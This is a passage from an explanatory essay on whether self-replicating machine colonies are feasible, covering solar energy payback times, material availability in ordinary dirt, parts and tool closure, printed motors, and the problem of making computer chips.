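A replicator needs at least 30 MJ to free each kilogram of silicon from quartz, and rock can supply almost none of this energy. Freitas compared the possible energy sources in rock with the needs of nanoreplicators, which he estimated at between 100,000 and a billion watts per cubic metre of machinery. Living things use between 100 and a million watts per cubic metre.

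Ordinary rock is slightly radioactive, but Freitas's figures put the power this provides at no more than about a quarter of a millionth of a watt per cubic metre. Geologists usually give a higher figure for continental rock, around one millionth of a watt, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. NASA's lunar factory would need much less power for its size than a nanoreplicator, yet even at the higher figure it would have to collect all the radioactive heat from about 1,700 cubic kilometres of rock to reach its 1.7 megawatts.

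Heat from the Earth's interior reaches the surface at an average of 0.05 watts per square metre. Averaged over day and night, a sunny desert receives about 200 watts per square metre from the Sun, or 4,000 times as much. Going underground helps little, because an engine runs on a difference in temperature and the ground warms by only a few hundredths of a degree per metre. With a difference of 1 °C, an engine can turn at most 0.3% of the heat into work. Volcanic areas are an exception, but machines powered by a hot spring would lose that source as they spread away from it.

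Some bacteria live by oxidising the iron in minerals. This releases 0.75 MJ per kilogram of iron, compared with 16 MJ per kilogram of sugar. Freitas notes that most rocks have little left to oxidise. Even if a rock were 5% iron and all of that iron could still take up oxygen, a kilogram of the rock would yield less than 0.04 MJ, enough to warm it by about 40 °C. The Moon also has no air to supply the oxygen.

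Rock does contain one powerful fuel, uranium. Average crust holds nearly 3 grams of it per tonne, and a reactor that could split all of it would get about 200 MJ of heat from each kilogram of rock, several times the energy in a kilogram of coal. Ordinary reactors use mainly the rare form that makes up 0.7% of the metal, which cuts the yield to about 1.5 MJ per kilogram of rock, less than it takes to melt the rock. To get the rest, a replicator would need breeder reactors, which convert the common form into fuel, and a plant to reprocess that fuel, and it would have to build copies of both. Unless people supply it with fuel or reactors, a replicator on the surface therefore depends on sunlight.

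A machine that relies on sunlight is at a disadvantage compared with one that eats living things. Freitas estimates that a square metre of land carries an average of 10 kilograms of living matter, which contains about 100 MJ of usable chemical energy. He estimates that the same area receives at most about 10 MJ of visible sunlight in a working day, so a machine on bare rock would need at least ten days to receive as much energy.

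### How payback time limits growth

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. This time limits how fast a solar-powered colony can grow.

Suppose a colony has solar panels that deliver a power P, and building one more watt of capacity takes T joules. A watt is a joule per second, so joules per watt are simply seconds, and T is the payback time. If the colony spends all its power on new panels, its capacity grows at the rate

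dP/dt = P / T

which gives P(t) = P₀ × e^(t/T), where P₀ is the starting power. The growth rate r can therefore be at most 1/T, and the doubling time at least 0.69 × T. A colony whose panels pay back in 100 days cannot double in less than 69. It can beat 100 days only because new panels start contributing before the whole batch is finished.

If only a fraction f of the power goes into making new panels, the growth rate falls to f/T, where T is the payback time. Open Source Ecology's wiki page *The Energy Question Has an Easy Solution* applies this to ordinary panel factories. With a payback time of half a year and half the output reinvested, the growth rate is 1 per year, and one megawatt of panels grows to about the world's present energy use in 17 years. If a share d of the panels fails each year, the growth rate drops to f/T − d.

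A replicator has to build its robots, tracks and furnaces as well as its panels. If all this equipment forms a layer across the ground, with the panels on top, the payback time of the whole layer is

T = (mass per area × energy cost per kilogram) / power delivered per area

A good panel in a sunny desert could deliver about 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night. It would convert 25% of the 200 watts of sunlight to electricity and lose a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring. At 100 MJ per kilogram, a layer weighing 10 kilograms per square metre takes 1,000 MJ to make, which the panel would supply in about 290 days. A layer weighing 0.1 kilograms per square metre takes 10 MJ, or about three days of output. These times are the same for a colony of any size, because the sunlight it collects and the material it needs both grow in proportion to its area.

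The figure of 100 MJ per kilogram is Drexler's estimate of the energy needed to build carbon-rich products molecule by molecule, without much effort to save energy. Freitas uses it in his calculations and compares it with about 33 MJ to make a kilogram of diamond from carbon dioxide and about 38 MJ for plants to fix a kilogram of carbon. Freitas and Merkle calculate that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses about 48 MJ per kilogram to copy itself. Their early design for a molecular assembler would use between 3,800 and 15,000 MJ per kilogram, so even a layer of 0.1 kilograms per square metre would need between four and fourteen months to collect as much energy as it took to build. For larger machines, 100 MJ per kilogram is too high for bricks and glass and probably too low for electronics.

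By the same formula, the NASA lunar factory would have enough power to copy itself in well under the one year the team assumed. Its 100 tonnes and 1.7 megawatts, spread over a disc 120 metres across, average 8.8 kilograms and 150 watts per square metre. At 100 MJ per kilogram, a copy would take 68 days of full power, or about four and a half months if the factory stopped during the two-week lunar nights.

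Nanoreplicators could copy themselves much faster because they could be much thinner. Freitas considered airborne specks about two micrometres across that would convert 10% of the light falling on half their surface. They would weigh less than 3 grams for each square metre of shadow they cast. He estimated that 3 to 15 hours of sunshine would give them enough energy to copy themselves. Nobody knows how to build one, but the estimate shows that the supply of sunlight alone does not rule out copying this fast.

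### The payback time of today's silicon panels

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a regular survey from the Fraunhofer solar institute in Germany, puts the energy payback time of silicon systems at about one year, depending on location. The 2025 edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025) gave 0.9 years for southern Europe and 1.1 for the north. The range is wider across the world. For a rooftop system with panels made in China, *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021) reports 0.44 years in India and 1.42 in Canada.

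These figures do not carry over directly to a replicator. According to pv Europe, the Fraunhofer calculation converts the panel's electricity into primary energy, the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce it. A unit of electricity typically counts as two and a half to three units of fuel. If the panel factory runs entirely on electricity, the conversion does not change the payback time, because it raises the energy used and the energy produced by the same factor. But real factories also burn fuel for heat, and a solar-powered replicator would have to supply that heat with its own electricity, so its payback time would be longer than the published one. One calculation from American industrial accounts, which replaces all the fuel with solar electricity, gives about 1.6 years.

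With a payback time of one year, a colony can double no faster than every eight months, and with 1.6 years, no faster than every thirteen. Lackner and Wendt claimed that their auxons could double every three to six months. That would require a payback time of 4.3 to 8.7 months for the whole colony, including the robots, tracks and kilns. A colony powered by ordinary commercial solar farms would grow too slowly to match their claim, except perhaps in very sunny places.

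Much of the energy used to make a commercial solar installation goes into the thick glass, aluminium frame and steel mounting that help it last 20 years or more. A colony that doubles every few months has less need for such durability, because by the time its first panels fail, they are a tiny fraction of the total.

### A film that lasts one year

A solar power system designed on paper in 2026 takes this reasoning about as far as known materials allow. Every part is as light as possible and needs to last only a year. The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which a machine would unroll across the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with more than 10 kilograms for a typical commercial panel.

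Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, absorb the light, the upper one visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Perovskites are a family of crystals, and the ones in solar cells absorb light so strongly that a silicon wafer has to be hundreds of times thicker to absorb as much. Three sheets of plastic protect the layers, along with thin coatings of aluminium oxide against moisture and silica against scratches.

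The film takes 4.1 MJ per square metre to make with today's processes. The plastic accounts for nearly half of that, the moisture barrier for almost 30%, and the light-absorbing layers for only 7%. Copper cables to collect the current add 0.5 MJ, and a converter to raise the voltage adds 1.4 MJ. The total is 6 MJ per square metre. At 40 watts per square metre, the film generates that much energy in 1.7 days.

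Storage and long-distance transmission raise the cost, as the design's figures show:

| System | Panels (MJ per watt) | Cables, converters and lines | Batteries | Total | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, by day only | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | 0.15 | 1.7 days |
| Power used on site, day and night | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km line, by day only | 0.11 | 0.95 | – | 1.06 | 12.3 days |
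| 1,000 km line, day and night | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, but iron ore takes so little energy to obtain that they still take far less energy to build than lithium batteries. With a long power line, adding batteries shortens the payback time, because a line that carries power only by day has to handle the midday peak and needs about two and a half times as much conductor as one that carries the same energy at a steady rate.

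A desert colony would use most of its power where it collects it, so the figures for on-site use apply. Working only by day would remove the need for batteries, but furnaces at 1600 °C would cool every night, which wastes heat and can crack their linings. A colony could instead store some of its energy as heat in hot rock, which a furnace can use directly, without the expensive turbines needed to turn heat back into electricity.

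These payback times leave out the energy spent on factories and the days materials spend in processing, both of which slow growth further. They also depend on parts that nobody has tested together. The design assumes whole panels reach 25% efficiency. Philipps and Warmuth give 26.9% as the laboratory record for a perovskite cell, and large panels usually perform worse than the best small cells. Moisture and heat damage perovskites, and a year under thin plastic in a desert would test them severely. One of the battery's catalysts has run for only hundreds of hours.

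If the film delivered half the expected power and took three times the expected energy to make, the on-site system without batteries would still generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, which is short by today's standards. Replacing the system every year would then use less than 3% of its output.

### Whether dirt can supply the film

The design relies on a world economy with mines, oil wells and chemical plants, whereas a machine fed on rock, sand and air would have to get the same elements from ordinary ground. The table compares the amounts in one square metre of the film system, including cables and batteries, with those in the top inch of average crust (about 40 kilograms per square metre). The system amounts are derived from the design's total material requirements, and the crust amounts from textbook averages.

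| Element | Needed per m² of film | In the top inch of 1 m² | Area of dirt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 99 g | 13 g | 8 m² |
| Copper | 23 g | 2.4 g | 10 m² |
| Nickel | 7 g | 3.4 g | 2 m² |
| Iodine | 2.4 g | 0.018 g | 130 m² |
| Lead | 1.6 g | 0.56 g | 3 m² |
| Tin | 0.3 g | 0.09 g | 4 m² |
| Caesium | 0.09 g | 0.12 g | less than 1 m² |

The last column assumes that the machine recovers every atom, which no real process does at such low concentrations.

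Copper is the easiest shortage to avoid, because aluminium can replace it. Aluminium takes more energy per kilogram to make, but a wire with the same resistance weighs half as much, so the total energy is about the same. Using aluminium would make the converter bulkier.

Iodine is a much more serious problem, because the machine would have to process more than 5 tonnes of average rock to collect enough for one square metre of film. Heating that much rock to 1600 °C takes about 10,000 MJ, or eight years of the finished panel's output. Roasting it at a few hundred degrees to drive off the iodine would still use about a year's output. A perovskite film made entirely from ordinary ground would therefore take much longer than a few days to generate the energy used to make it, however good the rest of the design is.

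According to Freitas and Merkle, Lackner and Wendt relied on common elements partly to avoid this energy cost. The auxons' panels would therefore have to be made mainly of glass, silicon and aluminium.

### A panel of glass, silicon and aluminium

Silicon absorbs light weakly, so a cell needs a fairly thick slice of it. In 2025 Philipps and Warmuth gave a typical thickness of 140 micrometres and a silicon consumption of about 2 grams per watt. At the 22% average efficiency they report, a square metre of cells takes about 440 grams of silicon to make, of which about 325 grams end up in the cells. Most of the rest becomes sawdust when the crystal is cut, although factories can recycle some of it.

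The following estimate is for a frameless panel with two sheets of glass, resting on the ground. The energy requirements are round figures based on current industrial practice, with all the energy supplied as electricity.

| Part | Mass per m² | Energy per kg | Energy per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sheets of glass, 2 mm each | 10 kg | 10 MJ | 100 MJ |
| Silicon, purified and grown into crystals | 0.44 kg | 400 MJ | 176 MJ |
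| Aluminium contacts, cables and converter | 0.2 kg | 76 MJ | 15 MJ |
| Making the cells and assembling the panel | – | – | 50 MJ |
| Total | about 10.6 kg | – | about 340 MJ |

In a sunny desert, this panel would deliver about 35 watts per square metre and generate the energy used to make it in about 110 days. That is a third of the time today's average panel takes, but more than sixty times as long as the film takes. Silicon accounts for half the energy used to make the panel, compared with the 25 to 40% that Open Source Ecology gives for commercial panels, which also have frames and other parts. Most of the 400 MJ needed per kilogram of silicon goes into purifying it and growing the crystals. Splitting the quartz requires a minimum of only 30 MJ per kilogram, so a simpler way to purify silicon would greatly reduce the energy needed.

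A replicator would probably do worse than an established factory. If its cells were 15% efficient and it used 50% more energy, the payback time would rise to about eight months. The front glass also needs sand with very little iron, because iron tints glass and blocks part of the light. A colony can make mirrors from glass and aluminium, and could save some electricity by using them to melt the glass with concentrated sunlight.

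This estimate can be used to test the claim for the auxons. At 35 watts per square metre, doubling in three months allows at most 400 MJ to make everything on each square metre of ground. The panel takes 340 MJ, leaving 60 MJ for robots, tracks, kilns and furnaces. One auxon for every 10 square metres, at 10 kilograms and 100 MJ per kilogram, would use 100 MJ per square metre. Doubling in three months therefore looks unachievable with this kind of panel. Doubling in six months allows 800 MJ per square metre and leaves 460 MJ for the other equipment, which might be enough if most of it is ceramic. If the panel's energy payback time were eight months, the panel alone would use nearly all of the 800 MJ.

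An alternative is amorphous silicon, a disordered form that absorbs light in a layer less than a micrometre thick. Manufacturers have sold panels made with it, but large ones typically convert well under 10% of the sunlight. Using thinner silicon behind ordinary glass gains little, because the glass alone takes 100 MJ to make and the cells produce less power to recover that energy.

Freitas and Merkle describe a 1998 proposal by Ignatiev and colleagues for producing solar power on the Moon without conventional panels. A rover of 300 to 400 kilograms would evaporate materials extracted from the regolith and deposit them as thin solar cells. Making 25 watts of cells would take about 300 watt-hours of electricity, which the cells would generate in 10 to 12 hours. That time is calculated, not measured, and excludes the energy needed to build the rover. The electricity figure also appears to leave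 out the concentrated sunlight the rover would use for heat. The process relies on the Moon's natural vacuum, which a machine on Earth would have to create with pumps and sealed chambers.

### Plastic from air

A desert machine could avoid heavy glass by making plastic from air and water. Each square metre of the film and its cables contains about 70 grams of plastic, of which about 60 grams is carbon. Roughly 300 cubic metres of air contains that much carbon, but the machine would have to move more because it could not capture all the carbon dioxide. It would also need about 90 grams of water to supply the hydrogen.

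Plastic made from carbon dioxide and water takes more energy than plastic made from oil, because oil already contains most of the energy that ends up in the plastic. The theoretical minimum for polyethylene is about 45 MJ per kilogram. A working plant might use 120 MJ, including the capture of the carbon dioxide, compared with the 28 MJ that the film design assumes. This would add about 6.5 MJ per square metre, so the film system without batteries would take 3.6 days instead of 1.7 to generate the energy used to make it. Carbon is therefore a manageable problem on Earth, although the replicator would also have to copy the chemical plant.

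Amorphous silicon on such a film would need no iodine. At 6% efficiency it would deliver about 10 watts per square metre. If the machine could make the film using 30 MJ per square metre, the film would generate that much energy in about five weeks. The 30 MJ figure is a guess, because most of the energy would go into the equipment that deposits the silicon, and nobody has designed a version of that equipment that can be made from dirt.

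Alternatively, the colony could import the parts that are difficult to make. The perovskites and their thin contact layers weigh about 6 grams per square metre, and the silicon switches in the converter another 4. Together they make up about 7% of the film system's mass, or 10 tonnes per square kilometre. With these imports, the payback time could stay below four days, compared with about 110 for the glass and silicon panel. But deliveries would have to double each time the colony doubled, so the colony could grow only as fast as outside factories increased their production.

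## Making every part, including motors and computer chips

### A parts list that includes the tools

A replicator that has metal, silicon, glass and power must still use them to make every component of its copy, along with the tools that shape those components. To cut the teeth of a gear, for example, it needs a cutter harder than the gear, a motor to turn the cutter and bearings to hold the cutter's shaft steady. These add to the list of parts the replicator must make, and some of them require further tools. A replicator has parts closure when it can make everything on the list.

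The 1980 NASA team gave a simple test of whether such a list ever ends. Suppose that making each kind of part requires, on average, m further kinds that were not yet on the list. If m stays at 1 or more, the list grows forever. If m stays below 1, a machine that starts with N kinds of parts ends up with

N × (1 + m + m² + …) = N / (1 − m)

If each item on the list requires an average of 0.5 new items, the full list is twice as long as the original. An average of 0.9 makes it ten times as long, and 0.99 makes it a hundred times as long. A finite list can therefore still describe a machine far too large to deliver as a seed.

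In a real workshop the average falls as the list grows, because the same motors, screws and lathes serve many purposes. *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA report by Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), argues that the list must eventually stop growing. If people took apart every existing machine, they would find a finite number of kinds of parts. Making those parts takes a finite number of operations, and one machine can often perform several of them. A finite set of machines can therefore make every part, including the parts of those machines.

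The argument is sound, but a finite set of machines could be as large as a national economy. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories. They also describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned iron ore, coal and rubber into finished cars almost entirely in its own plants. The complex covered more than four square kilometres, and it produced cars, which is much easier than producing a second River Rouge. The NASA team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. Friedman, whom Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* also quotes, complained that people kept telling him self-replication was easy because von Neumann had already worked out the logic.

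### Four processes for a million parts

An appendix to the NASA study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, explains what it would take to prove that the lunar factory could make 100% of its parts. Engineers would have to list every screw, spring and rod in the factory, then show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. The team estimated that the list alone would take tens of thousands of hours of work, even for a simple system, and did not compile one.

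It started instead from the parts common to most machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. Industry uses perhaps 300 distinct fabrication techniques, and the team judged that four would probably be enough for the factory to copy itself:

- Plaster casting shapes most of the aluminium parts. The factory breaks the moulds and recycles the plaster.
- Vapour deposition condenses metal vapour into thin sheets for mirrors, solar cells and electronics.
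- Extrusion draws molten basalt into insulating fibre.
- A laser cuts, welds and polishes the castings, and slices metal sheet into wire.

At an average of 100 grams per part, a 100-tonne factory has about a million parts. The team assumed about 1,000 copies of each part, and so only about 1,000 different kinds. A casting robot could then keep one pattern of each kind in a library weighing 100 kilograms. The robot would mould 100 parts at a time, in 10,000 batches a year.

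That allows 52 minutes per batch and leaves no time in the year for repairs or rejected castings. A second robot would solve this, but the assumption of 1,000 kinds of parts is harder to defend. According to the appendix, an ordinary car has 3,000 to 4,500 parts, though many of these are identical. A factory with vehicles, robot arms, furnaces, lasers and acid plants would need very strict standardisation to manage with 1,000 kinds. The 100% figure is therefore a design goal supported by a plausibility argument.

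Tools deserve as much attention as parts, because the factory has to make them too. A laser can replace many other cutting and finishing machines, but the factory then has to build lasers. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, rejects lasers for this reason. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), he prefers to melt metal with an electron beam, because the electron gun is a kind of vacuum tube and his design already includes vacuum tubes for other jobs. On Earth, a replicator using an electron beam would also have to make vacuum equipment.

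### Bearings

Ball bearings appear on most lists of parts that a replicator would import, because they are light and difficult to make. The NASA appendix describes plaster casting as accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre over small distances. The balls in a good bearing must be round to within a thousandth of a millimetre or less, so casting is at least a hundred times too coarse.

But rough tools can produce precise parts. Manufacturers roll steel balls between hard plates with an abrasive, which wears down the largest balls and the highest spots first, so the balls can come out rounder than any part of the machine that grinds them. Machinists can make flat surfaces in a similar way, by rubbing three plates against one another in alternating pairs until no high spots remain. Aluminium oxide, which dirt can supply, is a suitable abrasive for steel. These methods take time and add machines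 to the list, but they do not have to start with a more precise machine.

A simpler option is a plain bearing, in which the shaft turns inside a smooth sleeve. The NASA team's list of common parts includes these sleeves. They usually waste more power than ball bearings and need lubrication. Desert dust would also wear them down, so the colony would use more of its output to make replacements.

### What the RepRap printer can make of itself

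The best-known machine that makes some of its own parts is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer. It melts a plastic thread and pushes it through a nozzle, which motors move to build an object layer by layer. According to Ellery, RepRap can print the plastic structural parts of another RepRap, but not the metal rods that stiffen the frame, or the motors, electronics and sensors. It also cannot assemble the parts, and it depends on people for its plastic and electricity.

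This is still roughly the case. Many commercial printers descend from RepRap designs, but their makers buy the motors, rods and circuit boards. Ellery's group used one of these printers for most of its plastic printing. Its paper on those experiments, *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025), still describes RepRap as only partially self-replicating.

Ellery based his case for replicators on the parts that RepRap cannot make. He argues that diggers, pumps, mills, lathes, robot arms and printers are all arrangements of motors controlled by circuits and sensors, so a printer that could make all three could make almost any machine, including another printer. In 2016 he concluded that self-replicating machines were within reach and that he could see no fundamental obstacle, though he expected the details to be difficult.

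### Printing a motor

Ellery's group has been testing this idea on motors for about a decade. Its first designs used wires of a nickel-titanium alloy that contract when heated, because he hoped that they would be simpler than a conventional motor. The 2016 paper and the 2025 preprint, which has not gone through peer review, report these results:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Printed plastic rotor, turned by contracting wires | The rough printed surfaces caused too much friction |
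| The same idea in aluminium and steel | It turned with good torque, but only about once a second |
| Vibrating fingers of quartz | Ellery dropped the idea because quartz is brittle |
| Conventional motor with a core of steel and plastic layers | It ran far faster than the wire designs |
| Flat rotor with coils etched on circuit boards | It reached 700 revolutions per minute |
| Coils of plastic filled with copper | Hot spots formed at only 3.4 volts, and the motor needed 12 |
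| Flat rotor with coils cut from copper foil | It performed about as well as the etched version |
| Complete motor with printed parts and foil coils | It ran at 700 revolutions per minute, with very little torque |

Ellery and colleagues call the complete motor a successful proof of concept but "too inferior for practical utility". They blame the coils. Thin ribbons of foil broke when the researchers wound them by hand, so they used ribbons 5 millimetres wide and could fit only 17 turns on each pole of the rotor. One of their earlier rotors, wound with ordinary wire, had 95. At the same current and magnetic field, torque is proportional to the number of turns.

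The other printed parts did much better. The group copied a commercial motor using a printed rotor and printed magnets, but wound it with ordinary copper wire. The copy reached 54% of the original's speed. A replicator could therefore probably print the magnetic parts and make the wire by pulling metal through smaller and smaller holes. It would need separate machines to draw, insulate and wind the wire. The group used a modified lathe for winding.

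For a replicator fed on rock, this motor's materials would be harder to make than its shapes. The researchers bought plastic filled with iron powder, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States printed the permanent magnets from an alloy containing neodymium. Ellery had written in 2016 that magnets of this quality were unrealistic for a lunar factory because lunar soil contains too little rare-earth metal. Another of the group's motors, which uses electromagnets instead of permanent magnets, is a better guide to what a replicator could make. Every part was printed except its steel shaft and copper coils. With printed gears, it was strong enough to close a hinged panel.

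In his 2016 plan, Ellery also proposed making coils from a poor conductor, Kovar, which is an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. He described it as highly conductive, but it has nearly thirty times the electrical resistance of copper, so a coil of the same dimensions would lose nearly thirty times as much power as heat at the same current. The 2025 paper suggests using aluminium instead, which is already the obvious metal for the replicator's other wiring. This would largely solve the problem because aluminium conducts much better than Kovar.

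The experiments did not test tool closure. The group needed three kinds of 3D printing, including a very large machine at Oak Ridge, and people assembled the motor by hand. A replicator would have to make those printers too. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery (2017) estimated that a working prototype, similar to RepRap but able to make its metal parts, motors and electronics, was six years away. Eight years later, his group was still developing a printer that would handle silicone and aluminium and include a milling tool. The printed motor is progress on one component, but it does not show that a complete replicator is close.

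### Sensors and solar cells

Many sensors are simple. A variable resistor can measure how far a joint has turned, and a quartz crystal produces a voltage when pressed. Ellery would grow the quartz from silica under heat and pressure, with a sodium compound to help the process. He would import the sodium to the Moon, where it is scarce, but desert dirt usually contains enough.

For light sensors, he chose selenium to avoid adding precise amounts of impurities to silicon. But selenium makes up only about 0.05 parts per million of the Earth's crust, so getting a gram of it would take some 20 tonnes of average dirt, even with perfect recovery. A desert colony that already makes silicon solar cells would do better to make its light sensors the same way.

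A solar cell is much easier to make than a chip because it has no microscopic circuit pattern. It still needs pure silicon, with traces of elements such as boron and phosphorus added to create two layers with different electrical properties. Ellery doubts that a replicator could do this consistently, and he puts the efficiency of untreated amorphous silicon at only 1 to 5%. Blue Origin's reported cells would weaken this objection if they perform well.

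His alternative is to concentrate sunlight with mirrors onto a metal surface until it is hot enough to give off electrons, which a second surface collects. He expects about 10% of the energy to become electricity. A colony would need roughly twice as much collecting area as with good silicon panels. A desert colony would also need motors to keep the mirrors pointed at the Sun, and would get little power under cloud or haze.

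### The computer chip problem

A modern chip factory costs around 10 billion dollars, by Ellery's estimate, and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. The most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns weigh at least about 150 tonnes, so one would outweigh NASA's lunar seed. A replicator could manage with much older and simpler chips, but it would still need very pure silicon, clean rooms, precise optics and a large stock of chemicals.

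The NASA appendix allows 7,000 kilograms and about 20 kilowatts for the lunar factory's electronics plant, while a table in the main chapter lists 3,000 kilograms. The appendix takes its figures from a personal communication. Even 7,000 kilograms leaves little mass for the machines that would make and repair the plant's own equipment.

Chip-making equipment is also very heavy compared with its product. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine weighing several tonnes might be 35,000 times as heavy as the few ounces of chips it contains. If it finished one chip a minute, it would take 24 days to produce its own mass in chips. The equipment's mass is therefore a bigger obstacle than its output, because a small seed would have to carry, and later copy, tonnes of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. Friedman concluded that chips are the first thing a designer should import for this reason,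 at least in the early stages.

In a larger colony, one chip plant might serve 100,000 tonnes of machinery and make up only a tiny part of it. The whole colony would then be a single replicator weighing 100,000 tonnes, and a smaller group that left to start a new colony would still need chips from the old one.

Nanoreplicators would avoid this particular imbalance. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's design for a molecular arm with about 50 parts and 4 million atoms. If it could place a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in about four seconds. Nobody has built such an arm, so the calculation shows only that not every technology needs such a high ratio of machine to product.

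### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

Ellery thinks a chip factory is completely infeasible for a replicator, so he proposes vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. In a tube, a hot metal electrode gives off electrons and other electrodes control their flow, so the tube can act as a switch or an amplifier. It needs only glass and a few metals, mainly nickel and tungsten. Tubes can also last a long time if they stay switched on. Ellery cites one in a BBC transmitter that ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years.

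The size and power consumption of vacuum tubes are much bigger obstacles. Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the 1940s, had 2,400 tubes and filled a room. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on one small chip. If each tube used 2 watts to heat its electrode, 2,400 of them would draw nearly 5 kilowatts, the average output of about 120 square metres of good solar panels in a desert. Each auxon has about 10 square metres of ground, so it could not power such a computer. Ellery thinks manufacturers could make tubes much smaller, but says nobody has demonstrated it.

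Memory would also be a problem. The NASA study estimated that its factory would need about 270 billion bits, but described this figure as probably too high. Ellery proposes storing programs in magnetic cores, tiny rings that each hold one bit. At about 0.3 milligrams each, 270 billion rings would weigh around 80 tonnes, nearly as much as the whole seed, and the factory would have to thread wires through every one.

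Ellery tries to reduce the need for computing by printing a small circuit for each task, modelled loosely on nerve cells, instead of using general-purpose computers. His group tested a circuit with two artificial neurons on a desktop robot, which steered around obstacles. This is enough for a simple reflex, which Lackner and Wendt's auxons would also rely on, but running a chemical plant or assembling a motor would need much more complex control. In 2017, Ellery wrote that his group had not yet printed any electronics, and the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* reports that he expected electronics to take much longer than the motor.

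Ellery's later paper, *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2025), treats closure as a ratio, comparing a replicator's physical output with the inputs needed to produce it. A slide presentation by Ellery applies similar reasoning to energy and information. The machine must generate more energy than it uses, and the instructions for building it must fit in its memory. One way to shorten the instructions is to use the same part for several jobs. For example, a motor with a heavy wheel can store energy, and a vacuum tube can help generate electricity as well as switch it. This is a sensible way to keep the parts list short, but each part will often do its second job less well than a specialised one would.

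### Importing the last few per cent

A replicator that imports its most difficult parts avoids many of these problems. Suppose a seed of mass M₀ makes a share c of every new machine and imports the rest. After n doublings, it has imported

(1 − c) × M₀ × (2ⁿ − 1)

in addition to the seed itself. For a seed of 100 tonnes, this gives:

| Doublings | Mass of the colony | Total imports at 99% closure | Total imports at 95% closure |
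|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 tonnes | 1 tonne | 5 tonnes |
| 5 | 3,200 tonnes | 31 tonnes | 155 tonnes |
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 1,023 tonnes | 5,115 tonnes |
| 20 | about 105 million tonnes | about 1 million tonnes | about 5.2 million tonnes |

Ten doublings require imports with about ten times the mass of the original seed at 99% closure, and more than fifty times at 95%. In both cases, half of the imports arrive during the last doubling.

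If deliveries cannot keep up, the colony stops growing exponentially. Suppose a 100-tonne colony with 99% closure doubles every year and can import at most 10 tonnes a year. After four years it reaches 1,600 tonnes. To double again in the fifth year it needs 16 tonnes of imports but gets only 10, so it adds 1,000 tonnes that year and every year after. After ten years it has reached 7,600 tonnes instead of 102,400. Saving the unused imports from the early years would help only a little, because 100 tonnes of imports over ten years can support at most 10,000 tonnes of new machinery.

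The colony also needs imports to replace worn-out parts. At 102,400 tonnes and 99% closure, it contains about 1,000 tonnes of imported parts. If they last ten years, it needs about 100 tonnes a year just to stay the same size. A colony that lost its supply would stop growing when its stocks ran out and then gradually break down. The need for imports therefore limits uncontrolled growth, and designers could withhold a part as a safeguard.

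The limit works only if the colony cannot find the part or a substitute nearby. Ellery's lunar design depends on imported salt, which supplies chlorine for making silicone plastic. Many deserts contain salt, so the same requirement would be a weak limit on Earth.

If a colony imported only chips, and each auxon needed one weighing a gram, the imports would make up less than a hundred-thousandth of the colony's mass. A colony the size of a football field, about 7,000 square metres, would have some 700 auxons. After ten doublings it would have more than 700,000, which would require only 0.7 tonnes of chips. A colony covering a million square kilometres would need 100 billion chips, half of them during the last doubling. Manufacturers worldwide ship roughly 30 billion microcontrollers, the small chips that control machines, each year. A colony that doubled every three to six months would therefore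 run short of chips before it reached that size.

### Starting with a simpler industry

A colony can increase its closure as it grows. In 2013, the planetary scientist Philip Metzger and three colleagues proposed starting lunar industry with crude equipment that cannot fully copy itself. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, each generation of machines makes a wider range of materials and parts than the last. The industry imports its electronics at first, then makes the simpler components and imports the chips. It makes its own chips only when it is large enough to support the chipmaking equipment.

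In a simple model, as little as 12 tonnes of deliveries to the Moon over about 20 years produces an industry with a mass of 156 tonnes and 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, 41 tonnes of deliveries produces up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots, so the deliveries are only about 0.1% of the final mass.

If a 100-tonne colony imports 5% of its new mass during the first doubling and halves that share with each later doubling, it imports 5 tonnes each time. Ten doublings then take 50 tonnes of imports, compared with 5,115 tonnes if the share stays at 5%. But by the tenth doubling the colony must make 99.99% of its new mass, so it still has to solve nearly all the difficult manufacturing problems, though with more time and a much larger industry. Metzger and his colleagues say that most of the technical progress still needed is in robotics and 3D printing.

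People could also do the jobs that machines cannot, either by remote control, as in the NASA design, or on site. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a lunar factory where people live and help with the copying. *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*, a Space Settlement Progress blog post on Ellery's work, suggests that factories with human guidance could come sooner than fully automatic ones. It also says his early machines might receive their circuits, motors and sensors from Earth.

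A guided factory would be especially practical in a desert, where workers could visit and repair machines by hand. But the workforce would have to grow with the colony. If every 100 tonnes of machinery needed one person, a 100-tonne seed would require about 1,000 people after ten doublings and about a million after twenty. Ellery argues that this is why people must have only a small role.

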